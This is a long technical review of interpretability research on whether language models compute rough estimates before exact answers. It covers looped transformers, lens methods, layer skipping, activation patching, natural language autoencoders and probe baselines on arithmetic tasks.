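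According to the formula, each layer accounts for part of the new x, adds the corresponding amount to the prediction, and passes the rest of x to later layers. Suppose the rule is y = 3x and the new x is 10. If the early layers account for 9, the prediction so far is 27, and later layers use the remaining 1 to add 3. The later layers don't use the 27, so if a researcher changed it to 20, they would still add 3 and the network would output 23.

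This network computes in stages, and a probe would find an estimate that improves from layer to layer. But the later layers don't use that estimate, so changing it would not affect what they compute.

### Models that apply the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, writes this as

h(r+1) = F(h(r))

where h(r) is the model's internal state after r loops and F is the repeated block. Researchers can stop such a model early or add loops and see whether the answer improves.

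*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to find the direction in which a set of 32 points in 16 dimensions varies most. The researchers ran it for 1 to 25 loops on one test set and measured the angle between its answer and the true direction. This error fell by a roughly constant factor per loop. With more training, the error curve came closer to that of the power method, a standard algorithm for this problem.

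Gradient descent can also shrink the error by a constant factor per step. The thesis *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that, for regression, a trained looped block performs one gradient descent step per loop, with the directions rescaled to speed up the descent. More generally, *Solve the Loop* (2026) shows that the distance to a final state shrinks by at least a constant factor per loop if the update F always brings nearby states closer together. It cautions that a trained model may not meet this condition.

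Results for looped language models are less clear. Ouro-1.4B can run its layers up to four times before producing each token. Merin reports that when the model answers grade-school math problems without written steps, its accuracy rises from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain comes at the second loop, which also improves the model's results on tasks without arithmetic. Accuracy counts only exact answers, so these figures don't show whether the early wrong answers were close.

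*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports something closer to a rough answer in the larger Ouro-2.6B. For 47+38, "eighty" is readable at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settles only in the fourth. This is a single prompt, and "eighty" could be the tens digit of 85 rather than an estimate of its size. Ouro's training also rewards a good prediction at the end of every loop, so some early guess should be readable there whether or not later loops use it.

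Their interventions suggest that later loops do more than build on an earlier result. In Ouro, they had to maintain a change to a concept in the model's state through all remaining loops, because each loop tends to restore the original. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every loop. Partway through, they replaced this encoding with that of a prompt that differed by a single word. The output always switched to the new prompt's answer, even when the replacement came after 12 of 16 loops.

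Huginn therefore doesn't need its first 12 loops to have run on the right question. But this doesn't prove that it ignores their result, because a self-correcting method would also recover. If Newton's iteration were computing 1/7 and the 7 changed to 9 partway through, the estimate would move from 0.1429 to 0.1020 and then 0.1104, close to 1/9. The prompts were also about facts, not arithmetic.

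Running a looped model for more passes than it was trained with can make its predictions worse, unlike adding steps to a method that converges. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), the loss of a 191-million-parameter looped model rose by 0.454 when it ran for eight passes, more than it had used in training. In a redesigned version, the loss rose by 0.060.

### The distance from ordinary language models

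The regression networks train on only one kind of problem and never see text. Their loss is the squared error, which shrinks as a guess gets closer to the answer. If the answer is 95, a guess of 94 has a much smaller loss than a guess of 40. Ordinary language models learn by predicting tokens, and their loss depends only on the probability they give to the correct one. Putting the rest of the probability on nearby numbers doesn't reduce the loss, so training does less to encourage an estimate that approaches the answer step by step. Addition also has a short exact procedure, while an inverse is much harder to compute directly.

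The layers of an ordinary model also have different weights, and repeating them does not simply refine the result further. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that naively running some middle layers of pre-trained models more than once lowered accuracy by several percentage points. A gentler way of repeating them avoided the loss, but standard techniques for speeding up a converging iteration gave no reliable further benefit. The paper interprets this as a sign that the repeated layers do not bring the model's state steadily closer to a fixed point.

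## Ordinary text: are early guesses rough versions of the final word?

Language models mostly predict words, which aren't ordered the way numbers are, so a rough answer can't be a nearby value, as 94 is to 95. If a model is about to continue "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin", a rough answer would be something like "a city", which narrows the possibilities to a group of related words.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose that language models work by "Guess-then-Refine". They studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At every layer, they used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked next token. They sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and those outside the top thousand make up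 35% to 40%.

The early layers strongly favor common tokens. In more than 75% of passages, Pythia's top prediction after the first layer is one of the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. The share of top predictions outside the thousand most common tokens rises from about 10% to about 40%.

Across the models, 60% to 80% of these early predictions differ from the final prediction. When the first layer's top token is rare, the final prediction is almost always a different token.

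Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the limited information available in the early layers. Attention has brought in little of the context by then, and previous research located much of a model's factual knowledge in the middle MLPs. The best guess at that stage is therefore one based on the overall statistics of text.

### Default guesses and estimates

An early guess is not necessarily a rough version of the final word. The table shows two kinds of guess that a middle layer might contain.

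| Prompt | Final word | Default guess | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Texas is | Austin | the | a city |
| The capital of France is | Paris | the | a city |
| The opposite of hot is | cold | the | a temperature |

An estimate changes with the answer, while a default guess stays the same. If the final word could be "cold", "Austin" or "Paris", an early guess of "a city" is an estimate because it rules out "cold" but leaves the other two. Guessing "the" every time gives no information about which of the three words is coming. It is like answering 260 to every addition problem, which is sometimes close but involves no estimating.

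Early guesses can depend slightly on the text and still be defaults. The first layer's vector already contains the current token, so it could favor "States" after "United" without using the rest of the sentence. A fair test would compare prompts that end in the same word but have different kinds of answers, like the three in the table.

Gupta and colleagues sorted the predictions by frequency, not meaning, so their main result can't show whether the early layers also contain an estimate. A layer whose top prediction is "the" could still rank "Dallas" and "Houston" above thousands of other nouns.

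Default guesses also complicate the finding that easier words need fewer layers. When the final word is a determiner such as "the", it first reaches the top rank at around layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives take until about layer 20. But a layer that favors "the" almost everywhere will be right whenever "the" is the final word, even if it has computed nothing about that sentence.

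### Whether the lens supplies the common words

The common words could come from the lens instead of the model. With the plain logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found that rare tokens dominate the early layers instead. They attribute this to the logit lens's well-known trouble with early layers and to the fact that most of the vocabulary is rare. The default guesses therefore depend on using the tuned lens.

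The way researchers train a tuned lens makes this a serious concern. Suppose an early vector contained no information at all about the next word. The lens would still have to produce some prediction, and the one that minimizes its training loss is

best fixed prediction = the average of the model's final predictions over the training text

Common words have the highest probabilities in that average, so a tuned lens would rank a word like "the" first even if the layer contained no guess.

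Gupta and colleagues checked for bias in two ways. First, they averaged the tuned lens's probability for each token over many passages and found that this average closely matches the final layer's. The lens therefore doesn't give common words too much probability overall. However, the fixed prediction above would pass this check perfectly, because it is the final layer's average.

They then retrained the lens for Pythia so that "the" counted only a thousandth as much in the training loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, which makes it unlikely that common words appear there only because they dominated the lens's training.

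The model's own output step could also favor common words. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, reports a correlation of about 0.66 between a fixed offset in GPT-2 small's output step and the logarithm of each token's frequency. Removing the offset worsened the logit lens's median rank for the model's eventual prediction from 43 to 910 at the earliest layer. If Pythia has a similar offset, retraining the lens with less weight on "the" would not remove it.

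Gupta and colleagues also argue that a biased lens would produce common words at every layer, since they trained each layer's lens in the same way. This is good evidence that early vectors contain less information about the next word than later ones. But it doesn't show that the model itself guesses "the" and then revises it. Later layers receive the vector, not the lens's prediction, and the experiment did not test whether a preference for "the" affects what they compute.

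The tuned lens may also miss estimates. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find that it tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a model is computing something that does not appear in its output. They propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the remaining layers with a matrix of their average effects on the output. Early readings still depend on the choice of lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that its variant of the J-lens gives different early readings, with fewer incoherent tokens.

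### Questions with a fixed set of answers

Narrowing is clearer in multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues used MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, and three tasks with words as labels, including judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples.

In Pythia, the valid options rise to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and later layers determine which one ranks first. On MMLU, the top prediction keeps switching, somewhat favoring A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stays ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

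The middle layers identify the format of the answer when they narrow the whole vocabulary to four letters. This narrowing isn't an estimate of the answer to a particular question, because the letters are the same for every question and the solved examples already show that the answer will be one of them. The preference for "positive" is a default guess within the answer format.

Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to check the two phases without a lens. While the model worked on an MMLU question, they replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a sentiment problem. If they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. It answered "positive" or "negative" if they replaced the vector after a transition in the middle layers.

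The tuned lens predicted the location of this transition well in three of the four models. It did not in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked among the top tokens on the sentiment task.

The patching shows when the vector begins to determine which set of options the model uses, but not that the model needs the set to choose an answer. The model could work out the choice separately, perhaps at earlier token positions, and combine it with the set later. The researchers recorded only whether the output was a letter or a sentiment label, so the results also don't show whether the patched vector already contained the choice between "positive" and "negative".

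When an answer has several tokens, some of the narrowing happens from one token to the next instead of from layer to layer. Gupta and colleagues tested factual questions with answers such as "New York City". In Pythia, the first token of a three-token answer reaches the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New" is in the text, far fewer continuations are plausible. The model can use the earlier part of its answer without having held a rough version in its middle layers, as it can when it writes a product digit by digit.

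### What happens when a layer is missing

If later layers refine an early result, skipping an earlier layer should change what they do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school math problems. They ran the model normally and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. Then they ran it again but skipped one layer, passing that layer's input unchanged to the next.

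Let d(l) be the vector that layer l normally adds, and d′(l) the vector it adds when an earlier layer s is missing. The effect of s on l is

effect = length of (d(l) − d′(l)) / length of d(l)

An effect of 0 means layer l adds the same vector without layer s. An effect of 1 means the change is as large as the vector layer l normally adds. For each pair of layers, the researchers recorded the largest effect at any token in any of the problems.

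Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. The second-half layers still mattered about as much for the final probabilities. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers make important, mostly independent adjustments to the output.

They also skipped layers only up to a certain position in the text, then measured the effect on later positions. Skipping second-half layers had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore does not seem to produce intermediate results that the model reuses for later tokens.

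This is evidence against staged computation in the second half. If layer 60 used a rough answer from layer 50 to work out the exact one, skipping layer 50 should greatly change what layer 60 adds. But parallel computation would also make the layers independent.

Two other measurements support sharpening. In the first half of the network, a layer's addition tends to point against the current vector, which suggests that it removes information. From around the middle, additions tend to point the same way as the vector, which suggests that they strengthen existing features. They must strengthen some features more than others, since the final normalization would undo a change that only lengthened the whole vector. The logit lens's predictions also begin to approach the final ones around the middle.

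The match with sharpening isn't exact, though. The overlap between the logit lens's top five tokens and the final top five rises sharply in the second half of the network. If the answer were already settled at the midpoint, its top candidates should be visible there. Either later layers still change the candidates, or the lens can't decode them at the midpoint.

The effect on the output doesn't settle this either, because Csordás and colleagues measured the total change in the probabilities, not whether the top token changed. If skipping a layer lowers the top token's probability from 90% to 60% and raises its only rival's from 10% to 40%, the change is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, but the top token stays the same. If skipping a layer swaps probabilities of 60% and 40%, the change is only 0.28, but the top token is different.

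*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) used the tuned lens to track the top prediction in models of protein sequences, whose tokens stand for amino acids. The top prediction becomes more stable with depth, and later layers mainly adjust the probabilities. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar trend in GPT-2, where early predictions are plausible but wrong, the correct token appears around the middle layers, and later layers raise its probability.

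### Exceptions, and where refinement begins

Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that models use more layers on harder problems, as a longer chain of intermediate results would require. They found no sign of this when they compared math problems of different difficulty or factual questions with different numbers of steps. However, small transformers that they trained only on math did use deeper layers for later steps, so the transformer design does not prevent this.

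In at least one known computation, Llama 3.1 8B does more than refine a guess in the second half of its layers. When it converts 14 to February, it depends on a number that it computes just past the middle layer. Ten math problems might not include such a case, and it could be lost in an average over tasks. Qwen 3 32B is another exception. Its early layers appear to work independently, and it starts combining information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40 of 64.

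The point where refinement begins also depends on how researchers measure it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found the same general pattern. But for the 32-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, the layer where refinement begins differed across the paper's three measures.

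| Sign that refinement has begun | Layer, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Additions start to point the same way as the current vector | 46 |
| The logit lens's prediction has moved at least halfway to the final one | 57 |
| The logit lens shares more than 30% of the final top five tokens | 59 |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures based on the logit lens are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model, the same measure gave layer 1 on grade-school math and layer 24 on contest problems. The late layers in the table may partly reflect that the lens works poorly on Qwen models, a problem another group tried to fix.

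### Broad concepts before specific names

Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, read a middle layer by passing its vector through the model's last few layers before the output step. For layer 12 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, with five extra layers, the calculation is

logits = W · f₂₈(f₂₇(f₂₆(f₂₅(f₂₄(h(12))))))

where f₂₄ is the operation that layer 24 performs, and so on. The vector skips layers 13 to 23. With no extra layers, the method is the same as the logit lens.

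Lu and colleagues systematically measured confidence, the probability that a layer's reading gives to its highest-ranked tokens. They tested eight models on eight datasets, mostly with 100 samples each. Confidence rises through the later layers and usually stays low for longer on harder tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shortfall from full confidence, summed over those layers, is 1.78 for easy coding tasks and 3.05 for hard ones.

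For each model, the researchers chose the number of extra layers (1, 3 or 5) that most clearly separated easy tasks from hard ones, so the reported gaps are probably on the large side. Confidence also doesn't show which words a layer favors, since a probability of 30% counts the same whether it belongs to "the", "city" or "Austin".

The evidence that broad concepts come before specific names is only illustrative, because it comes from one prompt. Lu and colleagues asked the models for the world's most popular neural network architecture and some reasons. In Llama 3 8B, the middle layers yield the names of network types, "CNN", "RNN" and "LSTM". In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 12 to 18 yield words such as "I", "want" and "know". The researchers call this "qualitative evidence" that models narrow their search from "abstract intents to concrete entities".

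The Llama example resembles an estimate, since the candidates belong to the right category. But the last few layers may have helped produce those names from a vaguer vector, much as a probe can add two numbers itself. The Qwen example is weaker evidence, because "I want to know" is not a category that contains the name of an architecture, and it could simply reflect that the prompt is a question.

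A count of estimates over many prompts should include only top-ranked words that are wrong but in the right category, because whenever "Austin" ranks first, a city ranks first too. The scores for sums within 10 of the answer need the same correction.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) comes closer to measuring categories by counting features in Gemma 3 4B that respond before the model produces a noun. Features that respond to several nouns in one category become slightly more common after layer 15, then stay level until the last layer. The total number of features, many of them specific to one noun, grows from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. The paper hypothesizes that the broader features handle decisions about the category, but the counts don't show that the specific features depend on them.

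Categories may also be easier to read simply because there are fewer of them. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a model that produces text by gradually removing noise. From the first step to the last, probe accuracy rose from 59.8% to 62.3% for broad meaning and from 13.4% to 15.5% for the exact token. The broad label was much easier to read throughout, with no sign that it formed first. The study compared noise-removal steps rather than layers, but the same difference in readability could affect a comparison across layers.

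A category word can also come from the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Their lens showed "fruit" in some middle layers and "orange" across a range of layers. The instruction already mentioned fruits, so "fruit" isn't necessarily a step toward "orange". Similarly, an operand that appears in a middle layer isn't necessarily an estimate of the sum.

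Gurnee and colleagues showed that specific concepts in the middle layers can affect the answer. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the answer changed from soccer to rugby. Across 14 kinds of items, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. But both items in each swap belonged to the same category, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model used the category to choose the item.

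## Four ways of reading one multiplication, and why they disagree

Researchers who examine the same layer of the same model can disagree about whether that layer already contains the answer. For example, in an informal investigation posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher studied how Qwen 2.5 7B does small multiplications, such as 7 × 24 = 168. The researcher used the logit lens, a linear probe and an autoencoder that describes activations in words. In the comments, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team added patching experiments.

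Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and writes one digit per token, so it needs three passes to write 168. The table shows what each method finds about the next digit.

| Method | At layer 20 | At other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | The description contains the digit in 90.5% of cases | Not tested |
| Linear probe | Picks the digit in 50.8% of cases, and has it among its top three in 90% | About as confident at layer 5 |
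| Activation patching | The patched-in answer almost never comes out | The effect rises over layers 22 to 24 and is complete by 24 |
| Logit lens | The digit has a very low probability | The probability has barely begun to rise by layer 24 |

At layer 20, the digit is present, half present or absent, depending on the method, and by one method it is still absent at layer 24. The methods disagree because each decodes the vector differently. The autoencoder uses a whole language model, the probe uses a weighted sum, patching uses Qwen's remaining layers, and the logit lens uses only Qwen's output step.

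### Descriptions in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the first method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to restore the vector. Training reduces the average of

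error = ‖h − h′‖²

where h is the original vector and h′ the restored one. The autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between vectors.

This training goal does not require a description to be true, or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude. The descriptions still contain many false claims about the text the model was processing, so the researchers recommend trusting general themes over details.

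For 7 × 24, the descriptions mentioned other multiplication problems. When Qwen was about to write the 1, the description contained 9 × 12 = 108. For the 6 it contained 2 × 8 = 16, and for the 8 it contained 12 × 14 = 168. Each result has the digit Qwen was about to write in the same position, counting from the left. Over many problems, the digit in that position matched the one Qwen wrote in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the researcher shuffled the descriptions. The shuffled figure is above 10% because some digits are more common than others in products.

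The match doesn't mean that Qwen finds the 6 by multiplying 2 by 8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can reliably track a model's state even when its explanation of that state hasn't been tested. Here, the comparison tests only the digit, not the problem given with it. The researcher also found that the results given for these substitute problems were rarely correct, so "2 × 8" may mean little more than "6, in second place".

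A more serious problem is that the verbalizer can do arithmetic. If the vector contains 7 and 24, the verbalizer could multiply them itself, and the reconstructor could still learn to restore the vector from the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer could "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". They speculate that this is less likely with the verbalizer than with a method that receives the full text, because it gets only one vector.

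The researcher checked Qwen's mistakes for signs that the verbalizer was doing such calculation itself. Of 137 passes in which Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description contained that wrong digit in 88 (64%) and the correct digit in only one. So the verbalizer is not simply solving the problem correctly. But it started as a copy of Qwen, so it could make the same mistakes, either by repeating the calculation or by finishing one that Qwen had half finished. The count also includes passes in which Qwen had written a wrong digit earlier in the answer, and that digit may have influenced the next one.

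In a separate experiment, the researcher changed every 6 in a description to a 7, had the reconstructor turn the edited text into a vector, and put that vector into Qwen. Qwen wrote a 7 in only about 5% of cases. This could mean that Qwen doesn't yet use the digit at layer 20, or that the reconstructor lost the part of the vector that matters.

Even the 90.5% figure is weak evidence of when the digit appears, because the autoencoder for this model covers only layer 20. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that the choice of layer can affect what an autoencoder detects. They trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and injected a concept into the model at layer 12. The autoencoder named the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24.

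Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen3-8B answer competition math problems immediately, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned a plausible method. That count rose during the first 100 rounds of training and later fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better account of a calculation.

### Patching in real activations

The patching experiments avoid the reconstructor by using activations from real runs. The commenter ran Qwen on a large set of prompts of the form "For example, 7x24=168" and saved the residual stream at the equals sign and at the digits of the answer. The commenter then put three kinds of vectors into new problems:

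- the average over all problems with a given digit in a given place, such as a 6 in second place
- the average over all problems with exactly the same answer
- the vectors from a single other problem with the desired answer

Averaging removes much of the difference between problems that share a digit or an answer. If a layer held only the two inputs, the average for "6 in second place" would contain little more than a typical input. A single problem's vectors contain everything the model has stored at those positions, including any copies of the inputs.

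With all three kinds of vector, the patched-in answer had a very low probability at layer 20. The probability rose over layers 22 to 24, at slightly different layers for different digits and vectors. By layer 24, the patch fully determined the answer. This explains why editing the descriptions had so little effect. Real activations failed at layer 20, so even a perfect reconstruction would have failed there.

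The vector at layer 20 may still contain information about the answer, even though patching it is ineffective. The patch changes nothing at the positions of the two input numbers, so attention in later layers can still read 7 and 24 there and override a vector patched in from another problem. The ineffective patch means that the vector is not enough to determine the answer while the rest of the model processes the original problem.

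The verbalizer receives only the vector, with no original problem competing with it, and can use a whole network to compute what follows from it. A vector that contains the inputs and a half-finished calculation could therefore be enough for an accurate description and still have little effect on Qwen.

### Why the logit lens is late

By layer 24, patching in a vector can make Qwen's last layers produce the new answer, yet the logit lens barely detects that answer there. The commenter suggested that a change of basis might make the finished answer visible. If so, layer 24 holds the digit in a format that later layers can use but the output step can't decode. The tuned lens is meant to correct this mismatch.

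The same delay can affect a rough answer. If the model stored "about 170" and "exactly 168" in different formats, the lens might first detect the one the model computed second.

In Llama 3 8B, too, Yan's probes could read the carries several layers before the logit lens first ranked the correct sum highest. But a probe that succeeds early may be doing part of the calculation itself.

### A probe that does the arithmetic

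In response to the patching results, the researcher trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen. At layer 20, the correct digit was among the probe's top three predictions 90% of the time, so the researcher concluded that the verbalizer must do some of the arithmetic, but not much.

Whether the top-three figure indicates a rough answer depends partly on which digit is being guessed. For the first digit of 168, guesses of 1, 2 and 3 would narrow down the size if the number of digits is known, but three guesses for the last digit would leave numbers spread over the whole range. The researcher did not report results separately for each digit's place, or whether the three guesses were neighboring digits.

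The probe was also about as confident at layer 5, where the researcher doubted that Qwen had calculated anything. The researcher suspected that attention had copied information from the inputs to the final position, where the probe could use it before Qwen did.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose attention has only copied the two inputs, a and b, to the final position. The vector there is the sum of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b:

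h = f(a) + g(b)

A linear probe with weights w then gives

w · h = w · f(a) + w · g(b)

Each input contributes to the vector separately, and nothing in the vector combines the two contributions. If the vector represents size linearly, the contributions can be a and b, so the probe outputs a + b even though the model has not added them. If the vector represents the logarithms of the inputs, which Yuchi and colleagues could read quite well from several models, the probe can add log a and log b to get log(ab), the logarithm of the product, even though the model has not multiplied them.

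No weighted sum of the sizes of two numbers can match the last digit of their sum. As b goes from 59 to 64, 36 + b rises steadily from 95 to 100, but its last digit goes 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0.

Having the exact digits of both inputs in the vector would not help the probe. A linear probe can only add up what each input contributes separately, and neither input alone gives any information about the last digit of the sum. If a is 36 and b is equally likely to end in any digit, so is the sum, and the same holds for a fixed b. A ten-class probe trained in the usual way therefore does best by giving every digit a probability of 10%.

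A linear probe can therefore read the rough size of the sum as soon as the inputs arrive, but not its last digit. If the probe reads each of two numbers from 0 to 99 with a typical error of 3, and the errors follow a bell curve, its estimate of the sum has a typical error of about 4.2.

| Test | Share of sums that pass |
|---|---|
| Within 10 of the correct sum | 98% |
| Exactly right after rounding | 9% |
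| Correct last digit after rounding | 11% |

Such a layer would appear to contain a good estimate but no exact answer, even though the network had computed neither. If a later layer then computed the sum in a single step, a plot of probe accuracy by layer would show a rough answer followed by an exact one, just as it would if the network had computed the sum in stages.

Products are a little different, because one input can give information about the last digit. For example, if either number is even, so is the product. This may be one reason the probe on Qwen does so much better than chance at layer 5. The rough size and, after the first pass, the digits already written may also help.

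*When LLMs Multiply!!* (Yadav, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports evidence that probes do this arithmetic themselves, mainly from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yadav gave the model the same pairs of numbers in multiplication and addition prompts and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of the product. At layer 4, the probe had an R² of 0.987 on the multiplication prompts and 0.985 on the addition prompts. A model doesn't need the product of two numbers to add them, so the probe is almost certainly combining the inputs itself.

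A near-perfect R² can still correspond to a rough estimate. If the base-10 logarithms of the products have a standard deviation of 0.5, an R² of 0.987 leaves a typical error of about 14%, or a range of about 147 to 192 for a product of 168.

Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the exact product in 7% of cases, but its answers had the right number of digits in 93%. Yadav thinks the model has the product's size available and fails when it writes the digits. The addition prompts weaken that interpretation because the probe can detect a product's size whether or not the model has estimated it.

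### Baselines for what a probe gets for free

Shuffling the labels, a form of control task, exposes probes that memorize their training examples but not probes that add the inputs. A better check is to run the same probe where the network cannot have learned the calculation. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) did so in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, using small transformers that learn one step of the Collatz sequence:

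T(n) = n/2 if n is even, and 3n + 1 if n is odd

The transformer reads the digits of n in base 8, one token at a time, and writes the digits of T(n). The study trained linear classifiers on the network's activations and compared them with two baselines. One used an untrained network with random weights. The other, an input-only baseline, gave the classifier the digits of n directly.

| What the classifier reads | Remainder of n after division by 16 | First digit of T(n) |
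|---|---|---|
| Only the input digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained network | 100% | 85.2% |
| Network after 2,000 training steps | 100% | 93.9% |
| Network after 160,000 training steps | 100% | 99.5% |

Classifiers can read the remainder perfectly even from an untrained network, because the last two digits of n determine it. Without the baselines, a reader could mistake the perfect score for evidence that the trained network had learned about remainders. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem, because classifiers trained on random labels stayed at chance for every row.

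For the first digit of T(n), a probe on the untrained network also reaches most of the accuracy, but training the network adds 14 percentage points. The probe does better on the untrained network than on the raw digits because even random weights mix information from different positions, which gives the probe combinations it could not form itself. An input-only baseline can therefore underestimate how accurate a probe can be before the network is trained.

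In this task, the exact part of a number is easy to read and the rough part of the answer is hard. This is the reverse of the problem with a linear probe, which can produce a rough answer itself by adding two sizes. The model receives the input as separate digits, so a classifier can read the last one directly, while the first digit of T(n) depends on several of them. In an untrained Pythia-160M, classifiers could even read the last digit of T(n) well above chance. Which part a classifier can read without the model having computed it depends on the task and on how the model receives its numbers, so a researcher has to measure the baseline for the rough and exact parts separately.

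Training can also leave information in a network that its task doesn't require. As evidence, the Anthropic commenter pointed the researcher to *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained older kinds of sentence networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so distinguishing tenses could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

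Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors given to the networks. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, accuracy for the same kind of network fell to about 61%, still above chance. In a second experiment, networks learned to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted an irrelevant letter into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance.

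An accurate probe can also give very little control over the output. *Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, a personal project page, describes a probe on Qwen2.5 that, as early as layer 4, perfectly separated the five-digit additions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed at most 9.8% of the answers. According to the page, the probe detects how difficult a problem is, and the later layers don't use that information to choose a digit.

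### The shape of the probe

A probe can also miss information that is present. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared four probes on additions of three-digit numbers in Gemma 2 2B. Each probe had to identify the first digit of the model's answer from the vector at the equals sign. The linear probe outputs a single number, which the researchers round to a digit. The circular probe calculates two weighted sums, treats them as a point on a plane, and converts the point's angle into a digit:

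digit = 10 · angle / 360°

The linear probe performed poorly at every layer. A small neural network, the circular probe, and a probe with a separate linear score for each of the ten digits all reached about 92% in the last few of the model's 26 layers.

A simple calculation shows how badly even the best linear formula can fail to predict a digit from its point's two coordinates when the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle.

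| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reading | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The circle determines every digit exactly, but the linear probe gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9. After rounding, it can get only the digits 4 and 5 right, and only if 3.5 is rounded up and 5.5 is rounded down. The probe fails because a line has to put 0 and 9 at opposite ends, while the circle puts them next to each other.

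The type of probe can therefore reverse the apparent order of a computation. Suppose a researcher looked for the first digit of a sum with a probe that fits a single line, and for the last digit with a probe that scores each of the ten possible digits separately. If the model arranges digits in a circle, it could seem to compute the last digit before the first, even if it computed both in the same layer.

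The scoring matters too, because a low score on the exact digit doesn't rule out a rough answer. Sun and colleagues counted a reading as correct only if it rounded to the exact digit. A probe that typically missed the digit by 1.5 would be right only about a quarter of the time, yet it could still tell a sum in the 200s from one in the 800s.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, small neural networks could read each digit of the two inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could not reliably read the first digit of the sum until much deeper layers. If the probes could easily add the inputs, they should have succeeded at layer 5. In this model, at least, having access to the inputs was not enough for probes to read the sum's size early.

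The check is not conclusive, because each probe had only about 560 training examples. That may be enough for a probe to learn to recognize an input digit but not to add two numbers. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than read a finished answer.

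## A test that could separate staged from parallel computation

To find out whether a model uses a rough estimate of a sum to compute its last digit, a researcher has to change the estimate before the last digit has formed and see what happens to that digit. Reading a layer alone can't show this. The experiment proposed below combines published methods. Several studies have already carried out parts of it, though often in different models and for different purposes.

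### Choosing the sums

The test needs a model that writes each sum as a single token, as Llama 3.1 8B does, because it then has to compute the whole answer in one pass. The two variables are the sum's tens digit and units digit. The tens digit counts as a rough answer because it narrows the sum to ten consecutive values. A simpler rough variable, such as whether the sum is above 50, would have only two values, so a patch or probe could get it right by chance half the time.

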